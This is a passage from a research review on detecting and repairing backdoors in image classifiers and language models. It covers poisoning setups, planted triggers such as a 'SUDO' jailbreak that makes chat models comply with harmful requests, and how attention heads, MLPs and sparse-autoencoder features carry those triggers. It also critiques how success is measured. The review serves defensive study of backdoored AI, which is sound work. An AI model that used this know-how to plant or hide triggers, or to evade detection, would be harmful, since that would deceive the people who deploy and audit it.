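In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), A, Samavedam and colleagues also claim to remove semantic backdoors from a trained network. They fine-tune the network with an extra loss that penalises movement in the trigger's direction in activation space. The method acts on directions shared by many neurons and does not require a causal score for each neuron. They report better results than other defences in all their settings, and they introduce a semantic attack on photographs of celebrities' faces, for which they present the first defence. They also call semantic triggers "previously unsolved", although Sun and colleagues had already reported complete removal in 2024.

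No one seems to have published an independent test of SODA's repair step. Berta and colleagues tested its detection step, which did poorly on their networks. SODA repairs only what it detects, so it would have left most of those backdoors in place. The repair step would also have had no images to start from, because their attack has no victim class.

### Comparing a network with what it should have been

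Berta and colleagues propose a detector that does not examine neurons. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority checks a company that trains models for customers. Posing as a customer, the authority orders a model, specifies the data and training procedure, and tests the model it receives. It knows what an honest company would have done, but even honest training produces slightly different networks each time because the starting weights and the order of the data vary randomly.

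The authority therefore trains its own reference networks, typically 14 clean ones and 14 with backdoors of its own choosing, which need not resemble the company's. To compare two networks on one picture, it takes their lists of logits, z₁ and z₂, and computes the cosine distance

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

This distance is zero if the two lists are proportional, and grows as the networks differ more on which classes are likely. The authority computes it for many pictures and takes the standard deviation. Two clean networks tend to differ slightly on every picture, while a backdoor can cause large differences on a few, which raises the standard deviation. A suspect's score is the median of these standard deviations across the clean reference networks, and the authority chooses the cut-off that best separates its own clean and backdoored networks.

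In causal terms, training the clean reference networks is an intervention on the training data that sets the poisoning to zero. These networks show what the same procedure produces without poisoning, and the detector tests whether the suspect network could plausibly have come from that distribution. Berta and colleagues do not describe it this way, but it explains why their method, by giving up neuron-level attribution, can avoid assuming which layer holds the backdoor or that only one class will look unusual. When they planted a backdoor in every class, the detector scored a perfect 1.00 on Youden's J with CIFAR-10's ordinary test images, where SODA had scored close to zero.

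With a backdoor in a single class, and again using the test images, the detector scored 0.86 on CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training and 1.00 on those with either strength of adversarial training. Each set had 28 networks, so a score of 1.00 has a 95% lower bound of 0.80. The authority decides how the company should train the model, so it can ask for adversarial training to make detection easier.

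These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Berta and colleagues chose the distance and the standard deviation after comparing many combinations on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of a larger photograph collection. They then used the same settings on two other datasets, one of dog breeds and one of faces. All the networks in the table had ordinary training. The columns show which pictures the authority used for the comparison, and "generated" means pictures like the fruit above.

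| Dataset | Test images | Adversarially altered test images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Dog breeds | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Faces | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

On faces, the training images worked best, with a score of 0.71. An authority could find a good kind of image for each dataset by testing candidates on its own reference networks, but no single kind was reliable on all four datasets.

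It is unclear whether the detector would detect the green-car attack, which changed only 30 labels. For CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues added about 2,500 training pictures, an entire group of related classes from a similar dataset. They also found that the model often assigned unfamiliar pictures to the poisoned class, including many that had nothing to do with the trigger. Such a broad change in behaviour gives the comparison more to detect than a green-car backdoor, which might change the answers to only a handful of test images.

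The method also takes about 100 times as much compute as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference networks for as long as the task stays secret. It cannot check a network whose training data are private, and it could raise a false alarm if a company trained for fewer passes than it promised. It gives only a yes or no for the whole network, without identifying the classes involved or the weights to change, so a customer can reject a flagged model but cannot repair it.

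## 2023–2026: attention heads and backdoor vectors in language models

To repair a model, a defender has to change the parts that carry the backdoor. In language models, researchers have mostly looked for those parts among units larger than single neurons. Transformers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer adds to this vector through its attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can subtract one component's output and add a different output in its place.

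Most of the experiments used fixed words or phrases as triggers. Two used a style or a grammatical form, but the attacker still had to rewrite the text to produce it.

### Early MLPs in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, describe their work as the first attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) on text in which 3% of the passages contained a three-word phrase, such as "albert and james", followed by a toxic sentence. They also trained three-layer toy models on strings of positive and negative words, in which negative words followed one particular positive word.

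The attack success rate (ASR) here is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the model's output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor in GPT-2 was weak to begin with.

To locate the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the attack success rate to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing all the attention heads in any one layer from 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or higher. Replacing either module in layer 1 also weakened the backdoor, but the model then stopped producing coherent language. Replacing modules after layer 8 made little difference.

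In the toy models, the first MLP's output strongly favoured negative words on inputs with the trigger word, while no attention head's output clearly did. After that MLP, the internal states for these inputs formed a cluster separate from those for other positive words. Lamparth and Reuel infer that fine-tuning changes how the model represents the trigger word, and that the early MLPs turn that representation into the planted behaviour. Activation patching was inconclusive because copying in activations from inputs without the trigger disrupted the toy model too much.

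Lamparth and Reuel then tried to rebuild the backdoor from a few simple parts. They replaced an MLP with the function

f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + … + σ_r(a_r · h)a_r,

where h is the incoming vector and a₁ to a_r are the directions in which the MLP's outputs had varied most. The function measures how far h points in each direction and adds a multiple of that direction to the residual stream. The scaling factors σ are the only numbers left to adjust.

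Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with a simple function that used two directions for each MLP gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.19. Replacing both MLPs with their averages had reduced the ASR to 0.12, so the simple function recovered about 40% of what the averages had removed. With different scaling factors, the function lowered the ASR to 0.07. The model's average error in predicting text rose slightly in both cases, from 3.25 to about 3.35.

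The same replacement in an ordinary GPT-2 Medium with no backdoor produced an ASR of only 0.03. This rose to 0.06 when the researchers also overwrote 40% of the trigger phrase's initial representation with values from a swear word. The increase fits their account but is too small to be strong evidence that they had found the whole mechanism.

Another experiment suggests that the backdoor can form in more than one place. Freezing a single MLP during fine-tuning on the poisoned text lowered the attack success rate to between 0.12 and 0.14. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22, where ablation had found nothing, worked as well as freezing the one in layer 2.

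A defender who doesn't know the trigger could still compute the directions from any dataset that contains it. However, Lamparth and Reuel used prompts they knew contained the trigger to choose the modules and measure the effect of the scaling factors.

### Scoring attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads in two chat models with about seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than MLPs in GPT-2. They planted three fixed-trigger backdoors in each model by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%.

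| Backdoor | Trigger | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* before and after a news article | Classifies sports news as "World" |
| Fixed output | "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request | Refuses with one set sentence |
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" at a random position | Complies with a harmful request |

Yu and colleagues first trained simple classifiers, or probes, to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones using only the residual stream at the last token. From the first layer on, the probes were 90% to 100% accurate. This observational evidence shows that the models represent the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on that representation. A language model without a backdoor would probably also represent the word "SUDO" somewhere, and Yu and colleagues report probe results only for backdoored models.

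The next step does intervene. For each head, the researchers computed its average output ā at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then gave the model a clean prompt x, replaced the head's output a with ā and measured the effect on the probability of the planted response y′:

effect = P(y′ | x, do(a = ā))^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens in y′. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token, because long responses are improbable even if the model favours every word. For ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the whole response has a probability of about 0.001, but the formula recovers 0.5. A head's score is its average effect over many clean prompts.

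This method patches activations from a triggered run into a clean one, so a high score means the head's triggered activation can partly produce the backdoor behavior on its own. Most heads scored close to zero. The strongest head for the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2 was in layer 30 and raised the probability per token by about 20%.

The scores require triggered prompts and the attacker's intended response. They can help explain a backdoor that someone has already found, but a defender who has only a suspicious model cannot compute them.

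### Where the 90% comes from

Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depends on them. According to the paper's abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. The table shows the results for 32 of roughly 1,000 heads.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after ablation | Relative reduction |
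|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 9.68% | 90% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 100% | 69.53% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 3.52% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 91.94% | 30.65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 100% | 90.62% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 54.30% | 31% |

Only two of the six cases reach 90%, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, ablating more heads partly restored the fixed-output backdoor, raising the ASR from 82.42% with 16 heads ablated to 90.62% with 32.

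One of the two successes was also measured on few prompts. Yu and colleagues sampled 256 triggered prompts, but only sports articles count towards the ASR for the wrong-label backdoor. Every published ASR for this backdoor is a multiple of 1/62, so 9.68% is probably six articles out of 62, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20%.

The weak results may come from how the method selects heads. It ranks them by how well each can promote the backdoor alone, but ablation succeeds only if the backdoor cannot work without the selected heads. Backup heads like those that Heimersheim and Nanda describe could keep the backdoor working after ablation. Lower-scoring heads and the MLPs, which the method does not ablate, could also carry it. Work on Gaperon, a family of language models with backdoors planted during pretraining, likewise found a distributed circuit.

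The published ablation results include no comparison with 32 randomly chosen heads and no test of whether the model remains useful. Yu, Zhou and colleagues retitled the paper *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* for ICML 2026. The abstract repeats the figures of 3% and over 90% and mentions no test of usefulness.

### A vector that switches the backdoor on and off

The researchers also summed the average triggered outputs ā of the 32 highest-scoring heads into a "backdoor vector". They added this vector to the residual stream in one layer, at the last token of a clean prompt, to test whether it would activate the backdoor. They subtracted it on triggered prompts to test whether that would disable the backdoor.

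| Model | Backdoor | Clean prompts, vector added | Triggered prompts, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 48.39% | 1.61% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed output | 66.02% | 4.69% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 85.16% | 0.39% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed output | 48.05% | 25.00% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 26.56% | 55.86% |

Without the vector, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in every case. As a control, Yu and colleagues also built vectors from randomly chosen sets of 32 heads. Those changed the ASR by about ten percentage points at most, so the high-scoring heads carry information that can activate the backdoor. But the figures in the table are for the best layer in each case, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do less well.

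Subtracting the vector also removes whatever the heads contribute to ordinary answers, because the vector is their whole average output on triggered prompts rather than the difference between their average outputs on triggered and clean prompts. Suppose a head's output in some direction averages 5 with the trigger and 3 without it. Subtracting 5 from a triggered run leaves an average of 0, whereas subtracting the difference of 2 would restore the normal average of 3. Setting the head's output to zero has the same problem.

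Subtracting the vector pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction rather than simply removing what the heads added. The vector had almost no effect when the researchers applied it after layer 27, but the strongest head for the fixed-output backdoor in Llama-2 is in layer 30. Subtracting the vector at an earlier layer cannot remove that head's contribution, because the head has not yet added anything.

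A semantic trigger would make the vector harder to interpret. The triggered prompts in these experiments were ordinary prompts with a phrase added, so the average head outputs for triggered and clean prompts differ only because of that phrase. If the trigger were a topic, such as a certain politician, the difference would also include what the heads normally contribute to text about that politician. Subtracting the vector could then stop the planted behaviour by removing information the model uses to represent the topic.

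### Refusals that the attack success rate does not count

For the fixed-output backdoor, Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response contains the exact text "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In 2026, an independent researcher repeated these experiments on both models using the published code, got similar success rates, and then examined the responses that did not contain this text.

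After the ablation of 32 heads in Llama-2, the attack still succeeded on about 99% of new triggered prompts when all refusals were counted. The exact refusal sentence appeared in 65% of responses, but 58 of the 256 responses contained some variation on "We are sorry" instead. Counting all refusals rather than only the exact sentence lowered the ablation's measured success from about 30% to 1%.

To judge the responses, the researcher used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It sorted them into good answers, wrong answers, refusals and "strange" answers, which were appropriate but contained irrelevant remarks or small errors. The researcher then defined a behavioural attack success rate,

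1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected without the trigger).

The denominator accounts for the bad answers a model sometimes gives even without the trigger. If a repair replaced the planted sentence with a different refusal every time, the ordinary ASR would be 0% but the behavioural ASR would be 100%.

When the researcher subtracted the vector in Llama-2, 30.47% of responses to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. The behavioural ASR was therefore 1 − 30.47/65.63, or about 54%, down from 100% before the intervention. The vector was 46% successful by this measure, compared with 95% when measured by the exact sentence. In Qwen2.5, the corresponding success rates were 28% and 75%.

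The 46% figure is for the best layer. Layer 20 of Llama-2 looked best when responses were judged by the exact sentence, but 69.5% of its responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers, which implies that only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 were good. The ASR therefore exaggerated the effect and favored the wrong layer.

Ablating heads also harmed responses to ordinary prompts. In Qwen2.5, the harm began when just two heads were ablated, before the backdoor had noticeably weakened, and the model started refusing harmless requests. A user would have to keep the heads disabled for every prompt, since nobody knows in advance which ones contain the trigger.

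The re-evaluation covered only two models and one backdoor, and it relied on a language model as judge. The researcher checked 280 of the judge's classifications by hand and disagreed with 24. After reading the judge's reasoning, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 of these cases and the manual check in 11, which puts the judge's accuracy at 95.4%. Reading the reasoning first could have biased the researcher towards the judge. But an error rate of 5% or even 10% could not explain a drop from 95% to 46%, and the repeated "Sorry" responses are easy to verify without a judge.

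This check did not include the two backdoors that reached the 90% reduction in Llama-2, and their success rates have different weaknesses. For the wrong-label backdoor, as with CBD, a low ASR does not guarantee correct labels. For the jailbreak, a response counts as a successful attack if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Refusing a harmful request is the right response, so wording the refusal differently does no harm here. But a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score.

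The researcher also noticed that prompts related in meaning to "Current year: 2024" activated the backdoor. If this is common, even a backdoor with a fixed trigger may respond to inputs that a search for the exact phrase would miss.

### Learning which neurons to remove

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a set of switches together to select which components to keep, rather than scoring components one by one. Five of the researchers, including the lead author, also worked on *Backdoor Attribution*, but this time they tested whether the repaired model could still give useful answers.

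SafeSeek gives every neuron in the attention modules and MLPs a mask of 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Gradient descent cannot train a binary mask directly, so SafeSeek trains a continuous score for each neuron, rounds it to 0 or 1 when running the model, and ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

The method learns two sets of masks at once. One should leave a clean model that answers as usual whether or not the trigger is present. The other should keep a small circuit that produces the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and behaves differently from the full model when it is absent. A further penalty discourages removing many neurons from the clean model, keeping many in the circuit, and letting the two overlap. Training uses only 100 examples and takes about half an hour, but the defender must be able to add the trigger to those examples and know the planted response.

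The researchers tested SafeSeek on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with three triggers. Two were fixed strings: a nonsense phrase that causes a refusal, and the letters "cf", which cause a jailbreak. The third was a poetic style that makes the model misclassify news. No single string captures this style, but it is not a semantic trigger in Sun and colleagues' strict sense because the researchers had another language model rewrite the articles as poetry.

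| Model | Trigger | Neurons removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Phrase | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | "cf" | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | Poetic style | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3 | Phrase | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 | "cf" | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3 | Poetic style | 0.08% | 100% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

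The poetic style was the hardest to remove on the training dataset in both models. In Llama-3.1, nearly a third of attacks still succeeded on a different collection of news articles, so the masks had partly adapted to the articles used to train them.

These results are more convincing than those for head ablation because the model also gave better answers to triggered prompts. For the phrase in Llama-3.1, the overlap between its responses and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% listed for the original model. Accuracy on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and everyday reasoning fell by at most 3.3 percentage points in the six cases.

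A failed version of the method shows why such tests are necessary. When the researchers left out the special treatment of rounding, the ASR for the phrase was also 0%. But the model solved none of the mathematics problems, its score on the knowledge test fell to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and its overlap with the reference answers was zero. By ASR alone, this model would have looked slightly better than the successful repair, which had an ASR of 0.4% on the second dataset.

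SafeSeek can also select whole attention heads. For the phrase trigger in Llama-3.1, removing 3.61% of the heads reduced the ASR to 6.6%, with almost no loss on the mathematics and knowledge tests. *Backdoor Attribution* removed about the same share of heads from Llama-2 for a similar refusal backdoor, but the ASR was still 69.53%. The models and triggers differ, but the comparison suggests that removing a few heads can work if the method chooses them as a group.

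The paper's claim to have separated the backdoor from the model's ordinary abilities is less well supported. In Llama-3.1, the small circuit for the phrase contains about 1.7% of the neurons and produces the planted response every time. The overlap between this circuit and the clean model is 1.70% of all neurons, so nearly the whole backdoor circuit is still in the clean model. The researchers take the low overlap figure as evidence of separation. In Qwen3, the circuit contains 6.8% of the neurons and the overlap is 6.75%.

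The neurons that SafeSeek removes to disable the backdoor are therefore mostly different from those that can produce it by themselves. The few circuit neurons missing from the clean model may be essential, or other parts of the clean model may counteract the circuit.

### Disabling one head at a time

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) made one head at a time pay equal attention to its own position and all earlier ones. This disables a head more gently than setting it to zero, because the head still passes on information but can no longer select what to pass on. The five researchers who worked on both *Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* also worked on this paper.

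The trigger "Current year 2024" made a Qwen2.5 model begin its answers with "Aha". Disabling one attention head in layer 18 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 40%. In a second model, the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" unlocked harmful answers, and disabling one head in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered the ASR by 97% on average. Measuring these effects requires prompts with the known trigger.

These effects are surprisingly large, given that *Backdoor Attribution* found that zeroing the highest-scoring head in Qwen2.5 left the ASR at 100% for almost the same trigger phrase, though with a different planted response. The effects are also very similar across heads, ranging only from 39.8% to 43.2% in layer 18. If a few heads carried the backdoor, disabling the others in the same layer should have much less effect. The intervention may have disturbed the whole layer, and Lin and colleagues do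 not report how the models performed on other tasks with a head disabled.

Their defence, Locphylax, works without these measurements or knowledge of the attacker's trigger. The defender plants two new backdoors with known triggers and the same harmless response, "What can I say". An extra loss pulls the model's final-layer states for the two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that prompts with the attacker's unknown trigger then tend to move to the same region and produce the same response. In a second round of training, the defender pairs the known triggers with correct answers, which also tends to correct the response to the unknown trigger.

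Across three models and three fixed triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph), Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean data. The best alternative defence, which mixes in weights from a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning, averaged about 19%. Lin and colleagues also tested a grammatical trigger, rewriting requests to begin with an adverb, as in "Maliciously, write a script". With this trigger, the ASR after applying Locphylax was 23.07%.

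## 2026: tracing backdoors planted during pretraining

Most of the language-model backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning a finished model on a small dataset. An attacker without access to fine-tuning could publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Three studies from 2026 traced backdoors planted at this stage in one family of models, Gaperon. Its triggers are fixed phrases, so all three studies cover fixed triggers rather than semantic ones.

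Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, describe English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on two to four trillion tokens. The team planted two harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. After the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" they continue it in German. The training data contained 25,600 examples of each trigger, and each model was trained on every example only once. The table shows how often the triggers worked on 1,000 web documents held out from training.

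| Parameters | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

A causal experiment needs two runs that differ only in the trigger, and a measure of how far an intervention moves one run's output towards the other's. Gaperon provides both. A researcher can take any English passage and add either the trigger or a meaningless phrase of the same length. The model's logits then show whether French or English words are more likely to come next, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good or counts as a refusal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) similarly used a switch from English to German because it could be measured during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the model.

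### Heads that also handle ordinary French

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated whether the triggers work through separate attention heads or through heads the model also uses for ordinary French and German. They took 1,000 English passages, split each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another language model translate both parts.

To find the trigger heads, the researchers compared the real trigger with ten false ones, which were made-up Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger. They averaged each head's output over prompts with the real trigger and copied this average into runs with a false trigger. A head scored highly if copying its average made the first token of the French continuation more probable. Without the false triggers, the search would also have picked out heads that respond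 to any Latin phrase at the end of an English text.

A second search used no triggers. It compared French and English versions of the opening words, with a French continuation in both cases, to find the heads that normally carry the output language. The researchers then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

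which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If one list contains heads 1, 2 and 3 and the other contains heads 2, 3 and 4, they share two heads out of four, and the index is 0.5. Two lists of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

Across the three model sizes and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. The 8-billion-parameter model had five shared heads for French and six for German. It has 1,024 heads, so two lists drawn at random would share 0.1 heads on average.

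Random lists are a weak baseline, however. Both searches score a head by how much it raises the probability of a French word, so a head near the output that promotes French words tends to appear on both searches' lists. Comparing the trigger heads with those for an unrelated behaviour would be a harder test. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger takes effect through ordinary language heads, but not that the model uses these heads to recognise the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers run from 0 to 31, the most prominent shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers and found that the trigger's representation forms much earlier, within the first quarter of the network.

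Two other results support the idea that the backdoor reuses existing parts. Italian and Spanish have no trigger in Gaperon, yet the search for their language heads found many of the same heads, so the poisoning probably did not create them. For the head with the most overlap in each model, the average output with the trigger also usually resembled the output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six cases, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

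When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so a defender who deleted these heads would damage the model's German along with the backdoor. In the two larger models, the same procedure had almost no effect on French. The researchers suggest that extensive training on French gave the models several ways to produce it, in which case these heads can promote French but are not necessary for it.

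### From nine tokens to a French word

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy to interpret. Their score is the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words. Its median was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

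They made a corrupted run by replacing the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, then copied activations from the triggered run into it. The recovery formula is the same as for the green car, but here it measures how much of the planted behaviour returns. A recovery of 100% means the patch restored the full preference for French.

In the first phase, the model gathers information about the trigger at the last token's position. This information is initially spread over nine tokens, but the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last one. Restoring only that vector recovered about 1% of the effect at layer 3. Recovery then rose along an S-shaped curve up to layer 7, most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring the vectors at all nine positions recovered nearly all of the effect from layer 0 onwards, so the information was present from the start but took several layers to reach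 the last position.

Only attention heads can move information between positions, but no single head accounted for much of this transfer. Kulumba and colleagues tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest recovered about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero.

The backdoor depends much less on the order of the three words. Four of the five other orders still triggered it about 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, triggered it 70% of the time. The researchers infer that early heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together in the last position. A defender who searched only for the exact phrase would miss these variants, which work even though the attacker never trained the model on them.

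In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position, and no MLP seems to strengthen it. Patching in the output of any single MLP from layers 5 to 30 lowered the French score, with recoveries of −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the patched output and its corrupted surroundings, rather than to MLPs that suppress French.

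They also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they mostly indicated English through the middle and late layers, and French only at the very end. Yet overwriting the last position in any of those layers removed the switch to French, so the trigger signal must have been present there. The paper attributes this to the signal travelling in a direction orthogonal to the one that separates French from English. Changing a vector along one direction does not change its value along an orthogonal one, so a probe for French would not respond to the trigger.

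The researchers then tried to confirm this by measuring the direction itself. For each pair, they subtracted the English sentence's vector from the French one's, then compared the differences across pairs. These pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger seemed most hidden, they varied so much that, as Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge, their average gave no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The only remaining finding is that the language probes fail on triggered prompts.

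That failure may have a simpler cause. In the probes' training sentences, the text so far and the next word were always in the same language, so a probe could have learned to recognise the language of either. A triggered prompt is English text about to continue in French, so a probe that had learned to identify the language of the text so far would correctly output "English". One could check this with an English prompt that ends by asking for a French translation. If the probes indicated English there too, the trigger's signal would be no more hidden than an ordinary instruction.

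Yu and colleagues studied other models with other backdoors, and trained probes on triggered and clean prompts. These probes distinguished the two from the first layer onward. A defender who has triggered examples may therefore easily detect a signal that a defender looking for signs of French would miss.

In the third phase, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring only its output recovered about 63% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 contributed the next most, at 22%, but their contribution varied widely between prompts, and further tests did not establish what these heads do.

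These percentages cannot be added up as shares of the total effect, although Kulumba and colleagues describe them that way and assign the remaining 16% or so to smaller contributions and interactions. The 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30, at −5% to −20% each, would together contribute between −130% and −520%. The 63% figure means that inserting the last MLP's output from a triggered run into an otherwise corrupted run restores most of the preference for French. That output still depends on all the earlier layers, so the last MLP may play no part in recognising the trigger.

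### A bottleneck that cannot simply be cut

To test whether the signal has any other route, the researchers started from a triggered run and overwrote the vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Overwriting it at any single layer removed the preference for French. With random noise, the reduction exceeded 100%, meaning the score fell below that of the fully corrupted run. When they instead replaced the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of", the reduction was about 95%. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions had almost no effect.

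Some of this follows from how transformers work. The model computes the next word from the vector at the last position, so overwriting it in the last layer would stop any behaviour. In the first few layers, overwriting it destroys part of the trigger itself. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because a later attention head could gather the information again from the earlier trigger tokens, but evidently this does not happen to any useful extent.

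The position of the trigger may also contribute to the bottleneck. In the training examples, French began immediately after the trigger, and the test prompts ended with the trigger. The model therefore predicted the first French word from the position of the last trigger token. If the trigger came earlier in a prompt, the signal would have to travel further and might take several routes. A semantic trigger, such as a topic or a style, has no last token, so it need not produce the same bottleneck.

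Corrupting the vector at the last position stops the backdoor but is not a usable repair, because the model also needs that vector to choose a sensible next word in any language. With random noise, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or other degenerate text in six of ten test cases. Kulumba and colleagues warn that any replacement can produce nonsense. They did not measure how much ordinary ability the model loses.

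The noise also affected their estimate of where the signal forms. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect when the other trigger positions contained noise, but 47% when they contained common words. The researchers think the noise prevented later heads from working properly. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. The main path therefore does not depend on the choice of replacement, but its starting layer is less certain.

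### Detecting the trigger without controlling it

A usable repair would remove the backdoor's part of the vector and keep the rest. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to separate the two with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector x as a sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

Here b is a constant vector, each direction d belongs to one feature, and h is that feature's strength. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any token, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable property of the text. To ablate a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero and gave the model the rebuilt vector. To steer with a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger.

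They trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. To select features, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with two control sets: 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture. They needed the translation examples because a feature that only prepares the model to write French would also be active on triggered prompts.

The researchers ranked the features by F1, which combines precision P, the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggers, with recall R, the share of triggers that activate it:

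F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the last layer, for example, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, which gives an F1 score of about 0.32.

This three-way comparison did not include false Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used, so a feature with a perfect F1 could be responding to unusual Latin in general, or to the last word of the trigger alone.

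The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with SAEs trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained triggers. Each row of the table shows one SAE. "Steering" is the share of 100 English prompts without a trigger that the model continued in the target language when the researchers added the most effective feature. The last two columns show the share of triggered prompts that the model, with the SAE in place, continued in the target language before and after the researchers ablated up to ten features.

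| Trigger | Where the SAE was applied | Features in the SAE | F1 | Steering | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | MLP | 131,072 | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 32,768 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| French | Residual stream | 131,072 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| German | Attention | 131,072 | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
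| German | MLP | 131,072 | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 32,768 | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 131,072 | 1.000 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

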